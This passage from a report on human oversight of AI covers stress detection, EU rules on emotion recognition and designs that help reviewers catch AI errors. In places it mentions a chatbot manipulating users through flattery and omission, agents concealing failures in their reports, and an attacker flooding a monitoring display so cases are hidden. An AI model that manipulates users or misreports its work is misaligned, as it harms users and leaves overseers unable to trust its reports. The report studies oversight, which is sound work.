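These estimates assume bell-shaped distributions and adjust for the effects of posture, sex and session order. A monitor that compared each person's readings with their normal ones would do better. From heart recordings of both of a person's sessions, it could identify the stressful one about 78% of the time.

The questionnaire did best, but the participants knew which judges had been unpleasant. That doesn't mean they would have noticed any damage to their own judgement.

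Posture affected heart rate nearly as much as stress did. Heart rate was about 7 beats a minute higher in the stressful session than in the friendly one, and about 6 beats higher in people who stood than in people who sat. An office that ignored posture could therefore mistake standing for stress. The equipment was also unreliable. Even with researchers looking after it, only 70 of the 105 participants had complete heart recordings for both sessions.

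The researchers used software to score 20 facial muscle movements in each frame of video. These movements differed between the sessions. People looked less friendly during the Trier test but also less confrontational, and their expressions didn't fit the familiar categories of fear, anger and disgust. The difference may have had more to do with conversation than with stress, since people tend to smile and talk when a friendly judge keeps asking them questions.

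Facial movements were almost no use for estimating how strongly each person had reacted. Once the researchers knew which session a recording came from, adding the facial data didn't significantly improve their predictions of cortisol, heart rate or self-reported stress. In a further check, 2 of the 19 usable facial movements were related to the rise in cortisol, but about one would be expected by chance.

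Cameras might still detect something this study missed. The researchers averaged each movement over several minutes, which would hide a brief grimace, and they suggest that people may have suppressed their expressions in front of strangers. But the study gives employers no reason to believe that a camera can identify which of two employees is under more strain.

Heart rate was a better guide, since it predicted the rise in cortisol with a standardised coefficient of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. But the manager wants to predict errors, which are further steps away. If heart rate is linked to errors only through cortisol and then impaired judgement, with each step depending only on the one before, the correlations multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that cortisol had a correlation of 0.3 with impaired judgement, and impaired judgement had a correlation of 0.3 with errors. The correlation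 between heart rate and errors would then be 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.05, which is close to useless for judging a single case.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because people are probably not impaired most of the time.

Suppose the reviewer makes 100 of 1,000 decisions in an impaired state. A detector has 80% sensitivity, which here means that it flags 80% of the impaired decisions, and 80% specificity, which means that it correctly ignores 80% of the others. It will flag 80 of the 100 impaired decisions and 180 of the 900 normal ones. Of the 260 flags, only 80 (31%) are true alarms. In general:

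share of flags that are true = (sensitivity × impaired share) ÷ [sensitivity × impaired share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − impaired share)]

The answer depends heavily on how common impairment is:

| Decisions made in an impaired state | Flags per 1,000 decisions | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 206 | 4% |
| 10% | 260 | 31% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% |

The last row resembles an experiment like Ringgold and colleagues', where half of the sessions are stressful by design. A detector that looked reliable in that experiment would be wrong most of the times it flagged someone in an office where impairment is uncommon.

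Even when an alarm correctly detects strain, the operator's decision may be right. In the earlier example, the reviewer got 8.5% of her cases wrong when calm and 10.5% wrong when pressure reduced her sensitivity. At those rates, the 260 flagged decisions would contain about 24 errors, compared with about 23 in 260 decisions picked at random. Even a perfect detector would hardly help, because it would flag exactly the 100 impaired decisions, and those would contain 10 or 11 errors, compared with 8 or 9 in a random hundred.

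The detector would be more useful if impairment raised her error rate further. If it tripled the rate to 25.5%, the 260 flagged decisions would contain about 36 errors, compared with 27 in a random selection. An organisation therefore needs to know how much worse people's decisions get under strain before it can decide whether detecting it is worthwhile.

Asking the reviewer how sure she is about each decision might work better. In the earlier example, rechecking the decisions she felt least sure about found more than twice as many errors as rechecking the same number at random. Stress could make her ratings less informative, but they at least distinguish one case from another, while a racing heart applies equally to every file she opens that afternoon.

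### What should happen after a flag?

A flag will usually be wrong, so the response to it should do little harm when it is. One such response is to send the case to a second reader. The main drawback is that this takes a colleague's time, but the claimant gets a more careful decision whether or not the first reviewer was impaired.

Pausing the reviewer takes more time. A five-minute break for each of the 260 flags would take nearly 22 hours per thousand decisions, including 15 hours for false alarms. If she earns a fee for each case, the pauses would also cut her pay and lengthen the backlog that was causing the strain. Five minutes might also be too short, because cortisol can stay high for 40 to 60 minutes after something stressful. A pause makes more sense before an irreversible action.

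Telling the operator about the flag might help. In Yip and Côté's experiment, people who didn't easily understand their emotions made less distorted choices once they learned the source of their anxiety. But the explanation they received was correct. This detector would give more than two false warnings for every correct one, so the operator might come to doubt good decisions or ignore the warnings.

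The office could also send flagged cases to a colleague without telling the operator. This avoids interrupting or alarming her, but she couldn't point out that she had just climbed the stairs. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff exactly what the system records and what it triggers, keep individual flags off the screen, and give managers no access to them.

### Giving a strained operator less to review

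In a September 2026 workshop paper, Conklin and colleagues propose reducing what a busy operator has to review. In their example, the sailor who runs a submarine's combat system also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. An AI investigates unusual activity and produces explanations for the sailor to check, but it produces them faster than anyone could read them.

The usual solution is to show people the cases that the AI rates as riskiest or is least certain about. Conklin and colleagues would also take account of how much attention the crew can spare. Despite the paper's interest in mental load, their system wouldn't measure it in the sailor's body. It would estimate load from data that the submarine already records, using rules such as these:

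| What is happening | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| A torpedo is in the water, or someone has fallen overboard | High |
| The submarine is tracking more than 15 other vessels or objects | High |
| It has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour | High |
| It is tracking between 5 and 15 vessels or objects | Medium |
| It is deep underwater, or the crew is training | Low |

For each explanation, the system would either let the AI handle the case and record it, show the sailor only the riskiest step, ask for a full check, or send the case to experts on shore. The sailor would see fewer minor cases when load is high and more when outside connections make an attack more likely. The system would treat load and attack risk separately, because a routine communications session can expose the network without taking up much of the crew's attention.

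This avoids wristbands and cameras, but it measures the situation rather than the person, so it would give the same estimate for a sailor who had slept well and one who hadn't. An office could make a similar estimate from the length of its queue and the number of staff off sick.

Conklin and colleagues haven't tested the system on real decisions. They call their central claim, that these data predict when people review less well, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

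Some of the design also needs work. It excludes certain activity counts because an attacker could manipulate them, but it uses alert volume to help estimate the sailor's spare attention. If an attacker could flood the display with alerts, the system might classify the sailor as overloaded and hide more of them. The paper also argues that the conditions that raise load cut the crew off from help. By the design's own rules, though, load is low deep underwater, where the submarine can't contact shore.

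The more basic risk is that the AI gets less human scrutiny when the crew is under most strain. As safeguards, the proposal keeps every hidden case for a later audit and regularly requires the sailor to review some cases that the AI would otherwise have handled. To test whether this is enough, researchers could plant known attacks among ordinary alerts and compare the proposal's catch rate with that of a system that uses only the AI's risk ratings, with people reviewing the same number of cases under both.

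### What EU law allows

EU law may bar employers from using body sensors to detect strain in operators. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI meant to "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except in systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, while the duties on human oversight have been postponed.

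The law's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, gives two main reasons. One is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is the imbalance of power at work. Ringgold and colleagues' results are consistent with the scientific concerns.

The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to emotions inferred from such data. They define it broadly, to include facial images, voice, eye movements, heartbeats, EEG and the rhythm of someone's typing. The guidelines then treat stress and fatigue very differently:

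| What the AI system does | How the guidelines treat it |
|---|---|
| Measures office workers' anxiety from their stress levels | Banned |
| Looks for burnout or depression among staff | Banned |
| Measures stress where it poses a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals | Allowed under strict limits |
| Detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
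| Infers mood from the wording of a text | Outside the ban, because the data aren't biometric |

They state that "the general monitoring of stress levels at the workplace is not permitted" on health or safety grounds. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, not property. Even then, the employer must show that monitoring is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The employer also may not use the data to assess performance. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses, such as certified medical devices, and assistance for people with autism.

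The benefits office would therefore struggle to justify a stress-detecting wristband. A wrong refusal can do serious harm, but it isn't much like an accident with dangerous chemicals, and a second reader would be less intrusive. A hospital might argue that a strained radiologist endangers patients' lives, but the guidelines don't settle that case.

The distinction between fatigue and stress could also be hard to maintain. Software might use the same heart recording to infer either, and whether the ban applies depends on which one it infers. The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

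This ban probably doesn't cover queue lengths and closing times, since they aren't obviously biometric, but other rules may apply. According to *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* on the Polish business site Forsal.pl, the Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, while a simple program that counts completed tasks may not be AI at all. Data protection law applies either way, and an employee's consent rarely solves the problem, because someone who depends on an employer isn't really free to refuse.

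### Safety and the worker's objections

The argument for monitoring overseers is that their mistakes can harm patients or claimants, who have no say in how tired or stressed an overseer is. Overseers also may not realise that they are impaired. The case for monitoring is strongest when the signal is closely related to the danger. For example, a driver who is falling asleep will soon stop steering, and an alarm can wake him in time. Stress is a weaker signal in claims review, because a stressed reviewer will probably still decide the next claim correctly, and an alarm can't identify which claim she is about to get wrong.

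Workers have reason to worry that an employer would also use the data for other purposes. A manager who sees that someone is flagged twice as often as her colleagues may act on that before there is evidence that she makes more mistakes. The comparison could also be unfair. In Ringgold and colleagues' study, women reported more stress than men but had smaller rises in cortisol, so which group looked more strained would depend on the measure.

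Monitoring may also add to the stress it is meant to detect, and the Commission's guidelines warn that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work. This is plausible because the Trier test induces stress in the laboratory by putting people in front of judges, and Ringgold and colleagues describe the threat of being judged by others as a key driver of cortisol responses. No experiment described here tested whether wearing a wristband has a similar effect, but a wristband that reports to the boss seems closer to being judged than one whose readings only the wearer can see.

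The guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results can't affect the person's job and the personnel department never sees them. These conditions would address much of the objection about discipline, but the results would still be weak evidence of whether a particular decision was wrong.

Similar restrictions may be coming in the United States. A California bill, AB 1883, would stop employers from using AI to infer workers' emotional states, according to Rosanes (2026) in *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*. According to Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, the state's proposed restrictions also cover collecting neural data, which could rule out EEG headsets as well as cameras.

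## Which review designs help people catch errors?

An organisation can change how overseers review the AI's output even if it can't tell when they are strained. It can ask them to decide before they see the AI's advice, point them to doubtful cases, or send some cases to a second person. Most of the trials below involve AI advice, but few put people under pressure. The evidence on planted errors comes mainly from tests of AI reviewers, and some of the evidence on forcing people to think comes from medical training without AI.

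### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. In the benefits office, the software could hide its recommendation until the reviewer had recorded her own decision. She would have to examine the file first, and any disagreement with the software would prompt a second look.

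In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in a study of 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with figures on how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. Others saw the same information only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

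| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People who saw the suggestion at once did no better than chance on meals the AI got wrong, since random picks from the list would have been right about 10% of the time. The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on those meals, but people would still have done much better with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them.

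Forcing raised overall accuracy by only 1 point, although it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. That improvement alone should have raised the total by nearly 5 points, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and wrong advice in this experiment.

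Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and also readier to object. If any rejection of a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, a rough estimate from these rates is that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. But about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion chose another wrong ingredient instead.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked these designs, but their ratings of how much they wanted to use each system hardly differed. The article also quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate this kind of friction better than people doing routine tasks. That distinction is hard to apply to a benefits reviewer,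 whose routine decisions have high stakes for claimants.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing might mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of those people's answers that had both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, which weakens the evidence for unequal benefits.

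*From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial, gives less support for answering before seeing the AI's opinion. Clinicians diagnosed cases with ordinary reference material, with AI as a first opinion, or with AI as a second opinion after their own. Compared with the group without AI, those who saw the AI first scored 9.9 points higher and those who answered first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.22). This suggests that answering first doesn't necessarily improve clinicians' overall results. It could still be a useful safeguard, because an average score can hide what happens on the few cases where the AI is wrong.

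Some review designs have failed to help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and others in which cognitive forcing didn't protect people from biased AI advice when they made decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing may worsen automation bias. In the heart-sound study described earlier, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer still performed worse as the AI performed worse.

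Training people to check their own thinking has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, which concerns diagnosis without AI, describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common thinking errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes. In another study, medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies made as many mistakes as before. If the check is built into an interface, nobody needs to remember to do it, which ought to matter most when people are busy.

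Answering first is one of the few designs that researchers have tried under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, hurried people followed wrong advice more when it came before their own decision than when they got help in other ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is closer to real work, but its result is less reassuring. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples by themselves, then made a final estimate with AI advice. The researchers measured how far the final estimate moved from the pathologist's own figure towards the AI's:

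weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the AI, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and the AI influenced pathologists more under time stress. Recording an answer first therefore doesn't stop a hurried expert from moving away from it. We also can't tell from this result whether these pathologists would have done worse if they had seen the advice first, which is the comparison an organisation needs.

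### Nudges that point to doubtful cases

A forcing design takes time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. A nudge draws people's attention to particular cases, and they can ignore it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a review design in a randomised trial with 72 physicians, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores even after 20 hours of AI training. The physicians in the new trial had also trained in using language models. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

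The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group saw two additional cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. To produce it, the researchers asked three AI models how confident they were in the recommendation and averaged their answers. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gives these rules:

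| Average confidence of the three models | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests | Red |
| Above that accuracy but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

If ChatGPT had scored 80% on the tests and the three models gave a recommendation 85%, 75% and 65%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red. The light turned green only when all three models gave complete confidence, and even then the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen.

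Each session lasted about 75 minutes, and the cases came in random order. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each answer on the range of diagnoses considered, findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This is good evidence that the nudge improved diagnostic reasoning, though the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to large. It is weaker evidence about catching errors, because the score covers all six cases, including three where the recommendation was sound. If the nudge made no difference in those three, it raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. But some of the gain might have come from physicians making better use of good advice, and the overall score doesn't show how much. We also can't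 tell which of the two cues caused the improvement.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital, because another AI model could perhaps spot them easily. The three rating models might miss an error that ChatGPT made on its own, and would then report high confidence in it. They might still catch some of these errors, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that different language models caught surprisingly different errors in scientific papers, although those errors were planted as well.

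The registration lists time constraints, financial incentives and fatigue as causes of automation bias, but the trial didn't vary any of them. A traffic light might work well under pressure because it takes a second to read. But a hurried physician might also accept everything that isn't red, relying on three AI models' ratings of ChatGPT's recommendation instead of checking the recommendation.

*AI Watchdog* compared brief warnings with warnings that also required people to reflect by writing a reply. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or leaving out important information. A second AI monitored the conversation. Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got a brief warning at the right moment followed 53.7%. Among those who also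 had to write a reply, the experiment detected no improvement over people who got no warnings.

The researchers suggest that composing a reply may have taken up attention that people needed for the recommendation, but they didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the written reply. Every decision it counted followed a manipulative message, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice. Still, the results are a reason to try the least demanding version of a safeguard first, especially for reviewers who are already overloaded.

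Participants rarely reported noticing the manipulation, even in the group that resisted it best. A warning can therefore help people even if they can't explain afterwards what it protected them from. People who were briefed about manipulation in advance reported it more often, but complied about as much as the group without warnings.

### When an explanation helps someone check

Explanations can help a reviewer judge whether the AI has good reasons for recommending a refusal, but the evidence that they improve oversight is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a plausible reason, which is that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

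Suppose the benefits software's explanation for refusing a claim is that the claimant's monthly income of €2,400 is above the €1,800 limit. This accurately describes how the software reached its recommendation and makes the refusal look well founded, but the income figure is wrong. A better explanation would show the bank statement line the figure came from, which is labelled "back payment, January to June". The reviewer could then see, without opening another document, that the software had treated a back payment as monthly income.

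The explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were of the unhelpful kind. When the simulated AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and gave detailed figures for replacing a different one. The figures did not point to the missing ingredient, although anyone who looked carefully at the photograph could have found it.

People did better in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where explanations were easier to check. In its two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, some saw a full explanation, and others saw a partial explanation, which the researchers hoped would make them work out the rest. People relied on wrong suggestions less with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full explanation, which gave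 them everything they needed to check the suggestion.

Many professional decisions are harder to verify than a path through a network. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. It adds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias among clinicians and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Pressure may make this worse. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, where people couldn't establish the truth, a deadline reduced sensitivity among those who read ChatGPT's explanations.

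An AI can also display how uncertain it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, its confidence. This group did no better than the group that saw only the explanation.

Displayed uncertainty could still help a reviewer decide which recommendations to check. Suppose the AI marks 50 of 200 recommendations as uncertain, and 12 of its 20 errors are among them. If she checks those 50 thoroughly and approves the rest without reading them, she will catch 12 errors, as many as the calm reviewer in the earlier example found by reading all 200, but she will miss the 8 errors the AI made confidently. Agarwal and colleagues found that people doing fact-checking already put in less effort when the AI is confident.

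*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows why it may be worth reviewing some cases that the AI doesn't flag. The study simulated how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors in SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States.

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Jurisdictions on target, staff review only flagged cases | Jurisdictions on target, staff also do ordinary reviews |
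|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the simulation, ordinary reviews helped more jurisdictions reach the target than a perfect AI did. However, the simulation assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, so it can't show whether people would do that or how the rate would change under pressure.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can't calculate a catch rate from its ordinary records, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to measure or train detection, solve this problem.

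The most careful recent examples test AI reviewers of scientific papers, but the method would suit human reviewers too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The researchers kept one clean copy of each paper and made three copies with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. They used only four because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. The clean copies show how often a reviewer objects to something correct.

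*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. Some were deletions of an important clause, so a reviewer had to notice that something was missing. Deletions would also be useful for testing reviewers in a benefits office, where a summary can mislead by omitting the date of a payment. Planting errors doesn't measure false alarms, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so the clean copies are necessary.

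To apply this, the benefits office could take claims it has already settled, give some of them a wrong recommendation and leave the others unchanged. It would mix both kinds into the reviewer's queue and make sure her decisions on them could never affect a claimant.

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose using planted errors in this way and call them "canaries", but they don't test the idea. They describe a missed canary as direct evidence that a person's judgement has deteriorated, and suggest employers could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining.

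Missing one seeded error is only weak evidence that a reviewer is under pressure. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 40% of the AI's errors when she is calm and 60% when she is under pressure, so a miss is only one and a half times as likely under pressure. Even if she misses 4 out of 8 seeded errors in a week, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Seeded errors are much better for comparing two review designs across a whole office than for deciding whether one person needs a rest.

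Seeded errors might also train people to find real errors, partly by making errors less rare. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 of 200 cases. In the signal detection model from earlier sections, a reviewer who adjusts to this error rate catches 16% of the errors. If the office adds about 8 seeded errors and she can't tell them from real ones, nearly 5% of the recommendations she sees will be wrong. Her best criterion for overriding the AI then falls, and she should catch about 45% of real and seeded errors alike. She would also override about four correct recommendations instead of fewer than one.

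This is a prediction from a simple model, and none of these studies tested whether seeding helps people catch real errors. The nearest evidence is that programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed. This suggests that telling reviewers promptly what they missed could help, but their measured catch rate would then no longer be typical of unmonitored work.

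Seeded errors take time to prepare and review, and the organisation has to keep inventing new ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, so it raises the same objections as sensors and activity logs. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. Reviewers who are penalised for missing seeded errors have a reason to learn what those errors look like.

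### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the advice

If two reviewers each catch 60% of the AI's errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4), and together they will catch 84%.

Misses are seldom independent when both people have seen the same advice. Imagine that 10 of the AI's 20 errors are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any one of them. The other 10 come with a convincing summary, and each reviewer has only a 30% chance. Each still catches 60% on average, but the pair does worse than before:

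| | Caught by one reviewer | Caught by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 obvious errors | 9 | 9.9 |
| 10 convincing errors | 3 | 5.1 |
| All 20 errors | 12 | 15 |
| All 20 errors, if misses were independent | 12 | 16.8 |

In general, for two equally skilled reviewers:

share that both miss = (average chance of a miss)² + variance of that chance across errors

The more the AI's presentation makes some errors hard for everyone to spot, the less a second reviewer helps. In the extreme case, where a summary is so persuasive that everyone accepts it, a second reviewer provides reassurance but catches no additional errors.

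In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. This suggests that pairing a junior with a senior radiologist would have helped less than their separate records imply. The experiment didn't test pairs, but in Shi and colleagues' study of people who supervise AI, panels of three that had seen the AI's suggestions correctly outvoted it less often than panels that hadn't.

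The second reviewer should therefore see the original file but not the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the evidence or have a third person decide. They may still share some mistakes, since an ambiguous bank statement can mislead anyone, but the AI's wording won't cause them.

This doubles the work, so an office might use it only for a random sample of cases and for decisions that would be hard to reverse. The random sample would also give an estimate of how many errors the normal process misses, without anyone having to plant errors. The case for hiding the advice rests on this reasoning and on experiments with separate readers. To test it, a trial would have to compare second reviewers who had seen the advice with ones who hadn't, on the same cases.

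### Choosing what an agent must ask about

An AI agent can take more steps on a long task than anyone could review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people then get tired of approving requests and stop paying attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) states that reviews get worse when requests come too often or people have to answer in a hurry.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. All of these are proposals, though some build on earlier experiments with other kinds of AI:

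| Proposal | What the overseer would do |
|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking |
| Action gating | Verify a consequential action before the agent proceeds, perhaps by choosing between options |
| Batch review | Examine a finished unit of work and all its changes together |
| Automated pre-checks | Leave simple properties to software and review only what needs judgement |
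| Reasoning probes | Answer a question before approving, such as what evidence would change her mind |
| Audits | Compare the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking for approval at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

Asking the user to review only selected requests could help her catch more errors. In the earlier example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. Suppose 100 of the requests are for actions that can't be undone, and 8 of the 10 harmful ones are among them. If the agent asks only about those 100, the user reviews a tenth as many requests, and the share that are harmful rises from 1% to 8%. With the same skill and priorities as the benefits reviewer, she would catch 4 or 5 harmful requests instead of 1 or 2. The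 2 harmful actions that can be undone would go ahead without her review, so she would need some way to find and reverse them afterwards.

The Singapore Consensus adds that organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if they have an independent measure of reliability. If they count only the errors users report, an inattentive user will make an agent look more reliable than it is, and the agent will get less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may train agents to produce confident summaries that a tired person will approve.

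The information shown with a request probably matters as much as how often requests appear. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan, and evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures when reporting on their work. A request to delete records should therefore show the actual command, the number of records affected and whether a backup exists, because the agent's description may be wrong. Offering several options may not be enough, since participants in Shi and colleagues' study often picked a wrong answer even when the right one was listed.

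Someone still has to decide which of an agent's many choices deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for software that would select those choices. Its examples include requirements the agent overlooked and small changes to what a program does. Such software could reduce how much users have to read, but it adds another AI, and users won't see what it leaves out.

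Batch review has a similar trade-off. A programmer who sees all the changes at once can tell whether they fit together, which is hard when she approves them one by one. But she doesn't see an early mistake until the agent has built on it, so batch review suits work that she can undo.

### How to test a design under pressure

Researchers need to vary both the review design and the pressure on overseers to find out whether a design works for those under strain. They could randomly assign people to the usual review process or a new one, and to calm or pressured conditions. Everyone would review the same mix of sound recommendations and ones with deliberately planted errors.

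For every case, the researchers should record whether the person rejected the recommendation, whether the recommendation was wrong, and how confident the person was in the decision. The first two give the catch rate and the false-override rate, from which the researchers can calculate d′ and the criterion. The confidence ratings show whether people are still less confident when they make mistakes. It would also help to check that the pressure raised stress, and to ask people afterwards whether they thought it had affected them.

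Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in catch rate from 60% when calm to 45% under pressure. They want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for two independent groups is

wrong cases per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the 80% chance of success. The formula gives about 170 wrong cases per condition. If the AI is naturally wrong 5% of the time, people would need to review 170 ÷ 0.05 = 3,400 cases per condition to see that many errors.

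That assumes the cases are independent, as though a different person reviewed each one. In practice, one reviewer handles many cases, and a careless reviewer will miss errors repeatedly. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (wrong cases per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's results

If each reviewer sees 17 wrong cases and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.6. The study then needs about 442 wrong cases per condition, or 26 reviewers who each handle 340 cases.

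Researchers can reduce this by having the same people work both calmly and under pressure, so that each person serves as her own comparison. But Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept their hurried habits after the timer disappeared, so the two conditions should be run on separate days in random order. Seeding more errors also helps. If 20% of recommendations are wrong, 850 cases contain the basic 170 errors. However, people then expect more errors and may catch more of them, so the result may not apply to an AI that is wrong 5% of the time or less.

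These figures are all for measuring the harm from pressure under one design. To show that a new design reduces that harm by 15 points, researchers must compare the harm under both designs, and each estimate has its own random error. They would need about 340 wrong cases in each of the four combinations of design and pressure, or 1,360 in total, before correcting for repeated cases. This may be why such experiments are rare. Several organisations could each supply some of the cases by planting the same errors in their ordinary work.

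| Design | Evidence that it helps people catch AI errors | Tested under stress or pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first and other cognitive forcing | Moderate but mixed. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but later attempts failed | Time pressure only. Answering first helped in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, but pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* still moved further towards the AI |
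| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Promising. One randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues found better reasoning, without separating wrong advice from right | No |
| Brief warning at the moment of decision | Limited. It worked in one small experiment on manipulation, in *AI Watchdog* | No |
| Explanations | Moderate when people can check them easily, poor otherwise | Yes, with time and money pressure, by Haduong and Smith. Results varied with the kind of explanation |
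| Displayed uncertainty alone | Weak. It added nothing detectable in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment | No |
| Seeded errors | Strong in principle as a measure, untested as training for human overseers | No |
| Second reviewer who hasn't seen the advice | Indirect. It follows from how shared advice misleads separate readers | No |
| Selective approval and evidence for agents | Proposals only, from Mitchell and colleagues and others | No |

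## What protects an overseer's judgement from stress and reward?

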